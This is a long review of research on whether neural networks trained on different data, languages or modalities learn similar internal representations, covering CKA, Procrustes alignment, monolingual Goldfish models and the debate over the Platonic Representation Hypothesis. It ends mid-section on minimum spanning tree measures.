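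So shared documents do make small language models more alike. But we can't tell from a positive slope how much of the similarity depends on them, even if a straight line fits the data very well. If CKA rose from 0.90 at zero overlap to 0.95 at full overlap, most of the similarity would remain even with no shared documents. If it rose from 0.30 to 0.95, most of the similarity would depend on sharing documents.

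The interpretation also depends on whether the two models in a pair started from the same weights. If their initial weights differed, the pair at full overlap (α = 1) provides the seed baseline that the comparison needs. If they started from the same weights and read the text in the same order, they would be nearly identical at full overlap, and the slope would exaggerate the effect of sharing documents. Li and colleagues don't specify which setup they used.

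The choice of training documents probably matters more in this experiment than it would for a large model, which sees most of its documents far less often. A full run had 5,000 steps of at least 4,096 tokens each, or more than 20 million tokens in total. Shakespeare's complete works have only about 900,000 words, so a model trained on half of them could read the same text dozens of times unless early stopping ended the run sooner. Two such models may differ because each has partly memorised its own half.

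The second is the size of the blocks. One eightieth of Shakespeare's works is about 11,000 words, or roughly half a play. If a play spans three blocks, there is a one-in-four chance that all three land in the same half. One model is then trained on the whole play and the other on none of it, so the two halves differ in their characters and settings as well as their sentences. Documents in TinyStories are much shorter, so each block contains many and the halves should match more closely.

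More text should reduce this second problem. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) describes a tiny language model trained on random subsets of a text collection. The variation in performance between runs fell rapidly as the subsets grew, and larger subsets drawn independently had nearly identical token frequencies. This agrees with the sampling argument, but the result is about the models' performance, not their representations.

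### Shared documents or shared tasks

Huh and colleagues had suggested a different cause of agreement. As models learn to do more tasks, fewer representations can serve all of them, so the models should become more alike. Li and colleagues tested this too. For language models, they treated each kind of text as a task. They trained each model on up to three corpora, chosen from stories, computer code, Shakespeare, textbooks, web text and Wikipedia articles. The models became more alike as they shared more corpora. But models that share a corpus also share its documents, so this experiment can't separate the effect of shared tasks from the effect of shared documents.

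To separate them, the researchers created 800,000 pictures of coloured shapes and digits and trained every classifier on the same pictures, changing only the labels. In one pair, the first classifier had to name the shape and the second the digit. In other pairs, the labels had one attribute in common, such as shape and digit for one classifier and shape and colour for the other. In the last pair, both classifiers had to name all three attributes. CKA rose as the labels became more similar, so training on the same pictures was not enough to produce the highest agreement.

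Li and colleagues then compared the causes using mutual information, which measures how much we learn about the CKA score from knowing the overlap. It was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared tasks, and 0.747 when the two increased together. They conclude that the combination has the strongest effect.

The figures don't support a ranking for language models, because the 0.566 comes entirely from image classifiers and the 0.360 is an average over image and text models. Also, mutual information measures how predictable a relationship is, not how large its effect is. If CKA always rose from exactly 0.90 to 0.91, the mutual information would be high even though the change was tiny, while a larger but noisier effect could score lower.

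It is also unclear what the task result implies for models trained on two halves of the same corpus. Both models are trained to predict the next token, and a random split gives them the same mixture of stories, code and articles. By Li and colleagues' definition, the models' tasks overlap completely even though their training sets share no documents.

### English models with no documents in common

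More recently, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each to test whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English. Each comparison paired a model trained only on English with one also trained on one of eight other languages. The two models' English documents came from the same pool and were either identical or completely separate. They compared both cases with a measured baseline for differences due to random seed.

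The researchers fitted a Procrustes rotation between each pair of models using 3,000 common English words. They then tested the rotation on 1,000 other English terms by measuring how much each term's position differed between the two models on 50 contrasts, such as white versus red or sacred versus secular. As a baseline, they compared English-only models that differed only in their seed.

When both models had the same amount of English, the average disagreement between seeds was 2.26 on this scale. The bilingual comparison added a median of 0.16 when the English documents were the same and 0.18 when they were separate. The difference of about 0.02 is 1% of the disagreement between seeds. When both models had the same total amount of training instead, the disagreement between seeds was 3.20, and the bilingual comparison added 0.53 with shared documents and 0.32 with separate ones. Separate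 documents lowered the disagreement here, though they should have increased it if the particular documents mattered much. The change was not consistently in either direction across the eight languages.

This suggests that particular documents matter less than random variation in training, but the models had learned from only 50 to 100 million tokens, and the baseline difference between seeds was high. Even two English-only runs gave mostly different lists of a term's 25 nearest neighbours. That much variation could hide a small effect of the documents. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained each bilingual model with only one seed, and this part of the experiment didn't compare two English-only models trained on separate documents.

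### Learning the same things in the same order

Models trained on different text might also resemble each other in how they learn. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Some models were trained on the Pile and others on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They included transformers and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, which process text by updating a running memory.

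The researchers tried to predict the log-probability each model gave to words in about 78,000 sentences. They used three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words. Early in training, the models' predictions came to match word frequency. Longer word sequences then gained influence while frequency lost some, and finally the weights of all three quantities levelled off. Every model went through these phases, although the timing varied. The three quantities explained 86 to 98% of the variation at the peak and at least half at every later checkpoint.

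Michaelov and colleagues counted the word sequences in the corpus a model was trained on, either OpenWebText or the Pile, then repeated the analysis with counts from the other corpus. The results hardly changed. For these coarse statistics, one large text collection can substitute for another, as the sampling argument implies. However, the two corpora aren't fully separate, because the Pile includes a later version of OpenWebText.

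The study also reports correlations of at least 0.93 between the log-probabilities of models with different seeds and architectures. These models were all trained on the same OpenWebText passages in the same order, so the correlations aren't evidence of agreement across separate data. They had also reached this level by step 80, when the models had learned little beyond word frequency, and stayed at or above it. Fehlauer and colleagues explain that such correlations can be high even when models give the same word quite different probabilities. For example, if two models had learned only word frequencies, but one exaggerated the difference between common and rare words, their log-probabilities would be almost perfectly correlated.

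Shared phases don't imply shared representations either, because they describe only the models' predictions.

### The experiment that is still missing

A short literature search found no experiment that trains language models on disjoint halves of a web-scale corpus and compares their hidden states. Comparing existing models can't substitute for such an experiment, because their training data overlap. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which compares models such as Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo, notes that completely independent training data are unattainable for models of this scale.

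The closest large experiment, *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), studied memorisation instead of representations. It trained 400 models on each of three corpora, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. Any two models shared about a quarter of their training documents, so the sets weren't disjoint. After 60 passes through web text, the models predicted 44% of tokens correctly in documents they had trained on, but only 28% in new ones. A comparison of models trained on split text should therefore use text that neither model has seen.

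The missing experiment needs several seeds for each half. With five models per half, there are 20 pairs that share their data and 25 pairs that don't. Call the variance of some output across seeds V_seed, and the additional variance from drawing a different sample of documents V_data. The expected squared difference between two models is then

same half: 2V_seed

different halves: 2V_seed + 2V_data

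Subtracting the difference between models trained on the same documents from the difference between models trained on different documents isolates the effect of the documents. This works directly for token probabilities. Hidden states need a score such as CKA or the Procrustes distance, but the comparison between the two kinds of pair stays the same.

More seeds make the estimate of V_seed more precise, but a single split provides only one comparison between two samples of documents, and that split may happen to be unusually even or uneven. Dividing the corpus into quarters would give six pairs of disjoint training sets, but each model would train on less text.

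After removing near-copies, the experimenter should also split the corpus in two ways. Splitting by document puts pages from the same website in both halves, while splitting by source randomly assigns each whole website to one half. If models agree equally well under both splits, their agreement doesn't depend on shared websites. If they agree less when the websites are separate, some of the agreement under the document split comes from nearly identical text in the two halves. The experimenter should also report results for common and rare words separately.

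Such an experiment is feasible with models of moderate size. Training ten models with 410 million parameters, each for one pass over half of the Pile, would take about half the computation of the ten existing PolyPythias runs at that size.

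## Do models trained on different languages arrive at the same geometry?

Monolingual models provide the strictest test of agreement because they share almost no training text and have separate vocabularies and weights. If a rotation still makes their hidden states match, the reason must be the world their texts describe, the features the languages share, or the design of the networks.

The sampling argument doesn't apply to models trained on different languages, because their training texts come from different populations. The evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers give one model a set of sentences, give the other model the translations, and compare the resulting representations.

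### Rotating one vocabulary onto another

Researchers first found such a match in word embeddings. These are lists of a few hundred numbers, one list per word, which a small network learns by predicting words from their neighbours. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained embeddings separately on English and Spanish text. They then looked for the matrix W that best carries each English vector xᵢ to the vector zᵢ of its Spanish translation:

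minimise over W: Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − zᵢ‖²

Mikolov and colleagues fitted W on the 5,000 most frequent words and tested it on the next 1,000. With several billion words of text, the correct translation was the Spanish vector nearest to Wx 53% of the time and among the nearest five 75% of the time. With much smaller corpora, these figures were 33% and 51%. More text made the vocabularies easier to match, although nothing linked the English and Spanish corpora. The researchers attribute the match to concepts grounded in the real world, such as a cat being an animal smaller than a dog. Their W could stretch the space as well as rotate it, but later researchers usually got better translations by restricting it to a rotation.

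If two vocabularies have nearly the same shape, it should be possible to find the rotation without a dictionary. One method trains a network to tell mapped English vectors from real Spanish ones, and adjusts W until the network no longer can. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) tested this method. It translated 82% of words correctly from English to Spanish and 45% from English to Hungarian, but less than 0.1% for Estonian, Finnish and Greek. Increasing the Finnish corpus from 12 million to 1.7 billion words didn't help.

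Part of this failure came from the method used to search for the map, so a score of zero doesn't show that no useful map exists. When Søgaard and colleagues started the search from words spelled identically in both languages, accuracy rose to 28% for Finnish, 31% for Estonian and 43% for Greek. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, changed the search procedure and reached 14 to 56% accuracy between English and four distant languages, including Japanese, where earlier methods had scored zero.

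The embedding spaces of different languages also differ in shape. Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019) estimated how well distances between words in one language match those in another, and found a weaker match for more distantly related languages (*Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*). *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) found that the best linear map varies across regions of the vocabulary, so a single map for all words is an approximation.

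The kind of text also mattered. Søgaard and colleagues trained English and Spanish embeddings on parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia or medical documents. The dictionary-free method worked when both embeddings were trained on the same kind of text, but its accuracy was close to zero otherwise. It also failed when the two embeddings came from different training algorithms. *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (2019) likewise argues that two vocabularies have nearly the same shape only when the languages and the kinds of text are similar.

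### From single words to sentences

A word embedding gives "bank" the same vector in every sentence, but a transformer's hidden state depends on the context. In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) trained separate BERT models on the English, French, German, Russian and Chinese editions of Wikipedia. They fitted a Procrustes rotation between models at each layer, using only 10,000 translated sentences. The rotation was accurate enough to find the translations of many new sentences.

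They also tested whether another network could use the rotated states. They froze the lower layers of the English model and trained new layers above them to identify names or analyse grammar in English text. Then they fed these layers rotated states from models of other languages, such as Chinese. This worked reasonably well, but usually less well than one model trained on both languages. Grammatical analysis transferred better than name recognition.

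CKA scores between the monolingual models were well above those for networks with random weights and only slightly below those for bilingual models. Both the scores and the advantage of bilingual training were smaller for more distant languages, so sharing one network did little to make the representations of very different languages more similar. All these models were trained on Wikipedia, whose editions cover many of the same subjects, so their training data had more in common than arbitrary English and Chinese corpora would.

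### Thirty-six pairs of languages

Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026 with models that predict the next token. They used Goldfish, a family of monolingual models with the same architecture but separate vocabularies and training corpora. The main analysis covers nine languages: English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, French, Russian, German and Japanese. Each model has 125 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 MB of text, with the amount adjusted for how many bytes each language needs to convey the same information.

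They compared the models on FLORES, a collection of sentences translated into many languages. They averaged each sentence's hidden states, giving more weight to later tokens because these depend on more of the sentence. At the last layer, the average CKA over all 36 pairs was 0.78 for matching translations and 0.17 in a control that shuffled one model's sentences.

For individual words and their translations, the average fell to 0.38, compared with 0.03 after shuffling. The models' representations are therefore more similar for whole sentences than for individual words. Averaging over a sentence may cancel out details specific to each language, such as word order and grammatical endings.

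The similarity rose with each increase in training text, from 5 to 10, 100 and 1,000 MB. The models trained on 100 and 1,000 MB also had about three times as many parameters as the others, so only the steps from 5 to 10 MB and from 100 to 1,000 MB isolate the effect of the amount of text.

Models trained on different languages learned similar geometry, but models trained on the same language were more alike. For example, the English model trained on 1,000 MB was closer to the English model trained on 100 MB than to any other 100 MB model.

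The Goldfish models might also agree because they have the same design. To check this, Zhou and colleagues compared five models from separate research groups, one each for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Average CKA was 0.71 for matching sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones. The Polish model uses the architecture of Qwen2.5, a multilingual model. If it also started from Qwen2.5's weights, it isn't strictly monolingual. But its scores are the lowest, and leaving it out raises the average for matching sentences to 0.76.

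Design may matter more in the middle layers. Within the Goldfish family, similarity was nearly constant from the first layer to the last. Between the English Goldfish model and Pythia-160M, an English model of the same depth and width from another group, similarity was high at both ends of the network but dropped in the middle. The same happened with two Chinese models.

### How much one rotation recovers

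Zhou and colleagues also fitted three kinds of map between the models: a rotation, an affine map (which can also stretch and shift the space), and a small neural network. They fitted each map on about 4,000 translated sentences per language pair and tested it on about 1,000 more. The table gives averages over the 36 pairs at the last layer. A retrieval is correct if the mapped sentence is closer in angle to its translation than to any other sentence in the pool.

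| Map | Correct among test sentences | Correct among test and training sentences | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.26 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 77.5% | 0.69 |
| Affine map | 81.4% | 66.3% | 0.44 |
| Neural network | 80.9% | 64.3% | 0.46 |

The rotation was best at finding translations, although the more flexible maps came closer to the target vectors. Overfitting can't explain this, because those maps also had lower errors on new sentences. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the rotation does better because it preserves angles, which the retrieval test depends on. An affine map, unlike a rotation, can shrink some directions. If the English state carries little information about one coordinate of the French state, an affine map can lower its squared error by predicting values close to that coordinate's average, but the coordinate then no longer helps to tell similar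 sentences apart.

Retrieval was even better in the middle of the network. In the larger pool, the rotation found 98% of English-to-French translations at layer 8 of 12, and 92% of English-to-Arabic ones. The middle layers may match well partly because the Goldfish models share a design, since similarity dropped when Goldfish models were compared with Pythia.

Even at layer 8, the rotation left a large error. For English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, the overall error was 79 to 93% as large as the target representations. Most of it lay outside the 50 directions in which the target states vary most. The models' representations therefore match mainly along a few dozen dominant directions, which is enough to pick one sentence out of several thousand, but they are far from identical up to a rotation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the remaining error may have little effect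 on what the models do. But the small variation in those other directions could still matter for some predictions, and geometry alone can't show whether it does.

### Moving a fact between models

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model can use the rotated states by writing them into models trained on other languages, a method called activation patching. The prompts asked for the capitals of 30 countries. Each test paired a donor country named in the English prompt with a different country named in the target model's prompt, giving 870 ordered pairs. The researchers replaced the state at the country's name in every layer from a chosen starting layer upwards, because changing a single layer at the end of the prompt had almost no effect.

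A trial counted as successful if the probability of the donor country's capital rose. Rotated English states succeeded in 66 to 85% of trials across the French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese target models. When each target model received its own state for the donor country, which required no rotation, 76 to 98% of trials succeeded. Random vectors with the same average and covariance as the English states succeeded about half the time, and unrotated English states succeeded less than half the time.

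The paper claims that patching "flips the prediction" in most cases, but these rates don't measure how often the model's answer changed. A trial would count as a success if patching France into a prompt about Italy raised "Paris" from 0.1% to 0.2%, even if "Rome" stayed at 60% and remained the model's answer.

The patch might also raise the probability of the donor's capital for a less specific reason. If it weakened the information that the prompt was about Italy, "Rome" could become less likely and many other capitals, including "Paris", more likely. Random vectors are a poor control for this because they don't represent a country. A better control would be to patch in a third country, such as Spain, and check whether the probability of "Paris" rises just as often.

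Zhou and colleagues describe a stricter test, in which the donor's capital has to gain more than the original one, but they mention it only for the affine map. The affine map failed because both capitals often gained, and the original frequently gained more, so they left the map out of the main comparison. The rotation's score on the same test would be more informative.

Other choices make the headline rates less precise. The researchers chose the starting layer that gave the best results for each target language. With a fixed starting layer, the English-to-German rate was 80% instead of 85%. They also scored only the first token of each answer, and the 870 trials aren't independent because they reuse the same 30 countries.

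The same rotation worked for other kinds of fact without refitting. Between the English and German models, rotated states beat random vectors on all seven relations tested, such as a landmark's city or a book's author, and the differences were clear for the four relations with the most trials. For a country's continent, the rates were 53% for rotated states and 5% for random vectors, so chance isn't always 50% on this measure. Together, the results are good evidence that rotated states carry usable factual content, but we can infer little from them about how often those states would change an answer.

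### Related languages, shared subjects and stray English

The Goldfish models agree less when their languages are more distant from each other. Zhou and colleagues report a CKA of 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. But a table in their appendix gives 0.85 and 0.77 for what appears to be the same comparison. Its averages over all pairs, about 0.80 for matching sentences and 0.24 for shuffled ones, are also higher than those in the main text. In both sets of figures, the models agree well above the shuffled baseline, but the gap between these two language pairs is less than half as large in the appendix.

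Differences in syntax correlated most strongly with CKA among the language distances taken from URIEL, a database of language features. The rank correlation was −0.64 for syntax, −0.44 for geographical distance and −0.37 for distance in the language family tree. Differences in the languages' sounds had no clear effect. Agreement was also weaker when the two models predicted their own languages less well.

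These measures overlap because neighbouring languages are often related and have similar grammar. Their speakers also tend to write about more of the same people, places and events, so the gradient could come from grammar, subject matter or both. The 36 pairs also involve only nine models. Each model appears in eight pairs, so the statistical evidence is weaker than it would be from 36 independent comparisons. Training the models on translations of the same documents would keep the subject matter constant, and any remaining gradient would have to come from the languages themselves or from differences in model quality.

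English text in the non-English corpora is unlikely to explain the agreement, although foreign text in a training corpus can teach a model some of another language. Zhou and colleagues ran a language classifier on 5,000 lines from each corpus. In the eight non-English corpora of the main analysis, it confidently identified at most 0.1% of the lines as English. That is about 1 MB in a 1,000 MB corpus, less than the smallest Goldfish models are trained on.

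Four more languages (Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic) also matched English well above the shuffled baseline. Their corpora are less clean, with up to 1.5% English in the Swahili corpus. The audit also can't detect translated documents, so two corpora with no lines in common could still contain the same news story or religious text in two languages.

The patching and rotation experiments cover at most the nine main languages, and all the rotations required translated sentences. Models much larger than 1.5 billion parameters remain untested, because most large models advertised as monolingual have seen some text in other languages.

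### One model with two separate languages

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* that a single model trained on two languages can represent them differently, even though it uses the same weights for both. They trained small transformers, typically with about 2 million parameters, on invented facts about when and where people were born and died. They wrote these facts in two artificial languages, each a set of sentence templates. The languages shared names, cities and years, but by default no other words.

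The models recalled more than 99% of facts when tested in the language they had learned them in. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40 to 100%, depending strongly on how many facts appeared in both languages during training. In one comparison, a model with 30% of its facts in both languages developed shared representations and recalled facts perfectly across languages. A model with 8% grouped its hidden states by language early in training and didn't achieve perfect recall across languages.

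Blum and colleagues found two further causes of separation. First, the language of a text helped predict the answer, as when Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often. Balancing how often each answer appeared in the two languages improved recall across languages, even when the languages had no more facts in common. Second, the languages were easy to tell apart. When the models read text character by character, recall across languages was worse with one language in capitals and the other in lower case than with both in lower case.

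Natural languages may be easier to unify than these templates, which share no grammar or word meanings. In bilingual BERT models trained by Wu and colleagues, sharing weights mattered much more than sharing vocabulary. Models with no shared vocabulary were only slightly worse at applying a task learned in English to another language. For Russian and Chinese, this ability fell to near chance when each language had its own embeddings and its own lower six of the eight layers.

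The separation inside a bilingual model is compatible with the agreement between monolingual ones, because the experiments measure different things. Blum and colleagues compared hidden states directly, without first rotating one language's states onto the other's. Without that rotation, the Goldfish models don't match either, retrieving only 0.2% of translations. Two languages inside one model could therefore have the same geometry in different directions and still look unrelated. Each Goldfish model also learned its facts from its own corpus, whereas a bilingual model asked in one language about a fact it has seen only in the other has to connect the two itself, without a rotation supplied by the experimenter.

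## Do large models from different developers grow more alike?

According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, large models from different developers should become more alike as they become more capable, even though they differ in architecture, training method and data. This is a stronger claim than that two models agree better than chance. Most of the evidence for it compares language models with vision models, and since early 2026 several groups have disputed whether the similarity scores used as evidence measure what they seem to.

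### The evidence from 2024

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and training images. They tested each model on a set of visual tasks, grouped the models by how many tasks they solved, and measured nearest-neighbour overlap within each group. Overlap was highest among the models that solved the most tasks.

They then compared vision models with language models, using captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models, then checked whether the same items were neighbours in both. For example, if the photograph of a lighthouse lies close to photographs of a pier and a ferry, its caption should lie close to their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The match was closest for CLIP models,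 which learn from images paired with text, and it weakened after those models were trained further on image classification.

The highest overlap was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, although chance was about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

### Three pressures and one proposed endpoint

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why models might converge. The first is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, an idea Li and colleagues tested with coloured shapes. The second is capacity. If one representation is best for a given objective, large models are more likely to come close to it, while small models may miss it in different ways. The third is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to find simple solutions, which Huh and colleagues expect to grow stronger with model size.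 The capacity argument depends on this bias, because a larger model can also fit the same data in more ways.

These pressures could make models agree without making them agree on anything in the world. To connect the two, Huh and colleagues describe an idealised world made of discrete events, where every event has exactly one image and exactly one text. A model learns by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time or were drawn independently. With enough data and capacity, the inner product of their representations becomes

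f(a)·f(b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together and c is a constant. Suppose kettles and cups each appear in 1% of short time windows, and both appear in 0.5%. They occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, so the logarithm is ln 50, or about 3.9. In the idealised world, images and texts have the same co-occurrence probabilities. A vision model and a language model therefore learn the same inner products, up to a constant.

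Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real images and texts don't correspond one to one. For example, a description can't fully convey the experience of a solar eclipse, and a photograph can't easily convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two models' representations can match only as far as their inputs carry the same information. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions improved the match between language and vision models. They also note that specialised systems may not converge at all, and that models may look alike partly because researchers favour similar designs.

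Even in the idealised world, models trained with different objectives can learn different geometries. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove this for two contrastive objectives, both of which train a model to tell related pairs from unrelated ones. As the data grow, a squared distance D in the first model becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the second, where t is a fixed setting called the temperature. If t is 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. The two models rank all distances in the same order, so they have identical neighbours, but their CKA stays below 1 however much data they receive. Real vision and language models don't differ in this way. Shi and colleagues found that allowing any order-preserving change of distances explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a simple rescaling and shift.

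### Translating embeddings without paired texts

Researchers can sometimes match the word embeddings of two languages without a dictionary, because the two sets of embeddings have nearly the same shape. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent work by Jha and colleagues (2025), who translate embeddings between models without paired data. Their method relies on cycle consistency, meaning that a vector converted from model A to model B and back should return to where it started.

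Cycle consistency alone can't identify the right map, because any invertible map and its inverse satisfy it. The converted vectors must also be distributed like model B's own vectors. This requirement narrows down the map only if the vectors form a distinctive shape, since every rotation would fit a perfectly round cloud equally well. Successful translation, unlike a nearest-neighbour score, is therefore evidence that the two models' vectors share an overall shape.

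It doesn't show where the shared shape comes from, since two text models could have it only because they were trained on much of the same web text. Koepke and colleagues also caution that results often taken as evidence of convergence come from restricted settings, such as unsupervised matching between images and text on datasets with only 100 classes.

### Removing the part of a score that chance explains

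Two unrelated sets of representations don't generally have a CKA of zero. If we shuffle the inputs of one model at random, the average score is

expected CKA = √(r_A · r_B) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of inputs and r_A and r_B are the models' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions in which their hidden states vary substantially. If both models vary equally in 256 directions and the test uses 1,024 inputs, unrelated representations still have a CKA of about 0.25. Large models tend to have wider hidden states, which can raise this baseline. The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap, by contrast, doesn't depend on width.

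Models with more layers can also look more similar even when they have nothing in common. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model have 288 pairs of layers, while a 40-layer model and a 24-layer model have 960. The highest of 960 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 288.

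Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects with a procedure called null calibration:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each image is paired with a random caption. Use the same shuffle for all of that model's layers, compute every score again and keep the highest.
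3. Repeat the second step many times, for example 200.
4. Sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one. For a 5% significance level, take the 191st smallest of these 201 scores as the threshold τ.
5. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

A perfect score stays at 1, and a score typical of unrelated representations becomes 0. Suppose a small language model has a CKA of 0.60 with a vision model and a threshold of 0.50. Its calibrated score is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20. If a larger language model has a CKA of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.65, its calibrated score is 0.05/0.35, or about 0.14. In this example, similarity increases with model size when measured by raw CKA but decreases after calibration.

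Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images as in the original study. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for the Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that concentrates on short distances showed no alignment after calibration. More capable language models therefore matched the vision models more closely on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are.

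Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours. They add that similarity has no natural scale, so calibration can provide evidence for or against convergence but can't prove it. A correlation of 0.45 is also consistent with some growth in global similarity.

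### Does calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues argue that the global trend may disappear because of how Gröger and colleagues combined calibration with the search over layers. The threshold for the highest score depends mostly on the layers with the largest effective dimension, which may not be the layers that match best. The procedure can therefore subtract the chance level of one pair of layers from the score of another.

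They tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models, using the highest score over all layers.

| Family | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
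| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Pythia kept its trend after calibration because its raw scores rose by 0.024 with each doubling in size, while its thresholds rose by 0.006. In the other families, the chance level grew at least as fast as the raw scores. When Shi and colleagues chose the middle or last layer in advance, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

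Their own evidence is limited, since they had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a trend within either family to be statistically significant. They also predicted that LLaMA-1 would keep its trend if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but the correlation fell to −0.88. This suggests that taking the maximum is itself part of the problem, whether it comes before or after calibration.

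Another of their results casts doubt on the neighbour trend. Before comparing models, Huh and colleagues clip extreme values in the hidden states and then scale every vector to length 1. With both steps, the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models showed trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap after subtracting the average chance score. Without the clipping, the trends reversed to −1.00 and −0.92. This result covers only one model family at one depth, but it shows that even growth in neighbour overlap can depend on whether extreme values are clipped.

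### From a thousand captions to fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues question whether 1,024 items are enough to test fine-grained agreement. In such a small collection, a photograph of a particular car may have no close match, so both models pick whatever other vehicles are available. In a collection of millions, the models may make different but reasonable choices, with the vision model picking a car in the same pose and the language model picking a caption about the same make.

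They kept the original 1,024 items as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger collections with near-duplicates removed. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, and the overlap between single nearest neighbours fell from 0.058 to 0.001. In a collection of one million items, more capable language models no longer matched the vision model better than less capable ones did.

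Ten neighbours make up about 1% of 1,024 items but 0.001% of a million. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of each collection, overlap stayed stable and the trend with capability returned. They infer that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

Shi and colleagues reply that the fall comes at least partly from testing at a finer scale, so it doesn't contradict the original result. They enlarged a collection from 256 to 16,384 images and measured how fast the overlap between two models' ten nearest neighbours fell. For each tenfold increase in collection size, the overlap shrank by a factor of about 3.7 for pairs of vision and language models, 1.6 for pairs of vision models and 1.02 for Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. Overlap due to chance alone would shrink by a factor of 10.

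This reply explains why overlap can fall, but it doesn't remove the objection, because two identical representations would have the same neighbours at every scale. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models that take the same kind of input kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 even in the larger collections. Vision and language models therefore stop agreeing on details that pairs of vision models, or pairs of language models, still largely share.

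Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, many of them newer than those in the original study. They fitted a line relating capability to alignment in the older models, then used it to predict the alignment of models stronger than any of these. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line's predictions were less accurate than assuming that all the new models had the same average alignment. The newer models did better on the tests but were no more similar to the vision model, and this also held for base models without instruction tuning.

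The trend partly continued when the researchers measured capability by how well a model predicts Wikipedia text or completes everyday descriptions, so the levelling-off depends on how capability is measured. A model can get better at arithmetic without changing how it represents a caption about a lighthouse. The researchers also held the vision model fixed, but the levelling-off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2.

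Short captions could limit agreement too, because they omit most of what a photograph shows. Koepke and colleagues gave language models generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Longer captions improved the match, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Agreement between vision and language models then reached 83 to 92% of the agreement among vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58% when measured by the rank correlation of all pairwise distances.

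The researchers conclude that the models differ mainly in fine structure, but one of their results doesn't fit this conclusion well. Among photographs of the same class, where only fine distinctions remain, the rank correlation reached 77 to 85% of the level for vision models. This is closer to that level than the correlation for the whole collection, so some of the disagreement must concern how the classes relate to each other.

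### Who is connected to whom, and how far apart

Gröger and colleagues contrasted local agreement with global disagreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the measures they compared differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap records only which items are close, whereas CKA depends on the numerical similarities between all items. The difference in results could come from the change in scale, from local to global, or from the use of numerical similarities.

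To separate them, You and colleagues used a global measure that ignores distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. For points at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, the tree links 0 with 1, 1 with 10, and 10 with 11. The overlap between two models is the share of links that appear in both trees.

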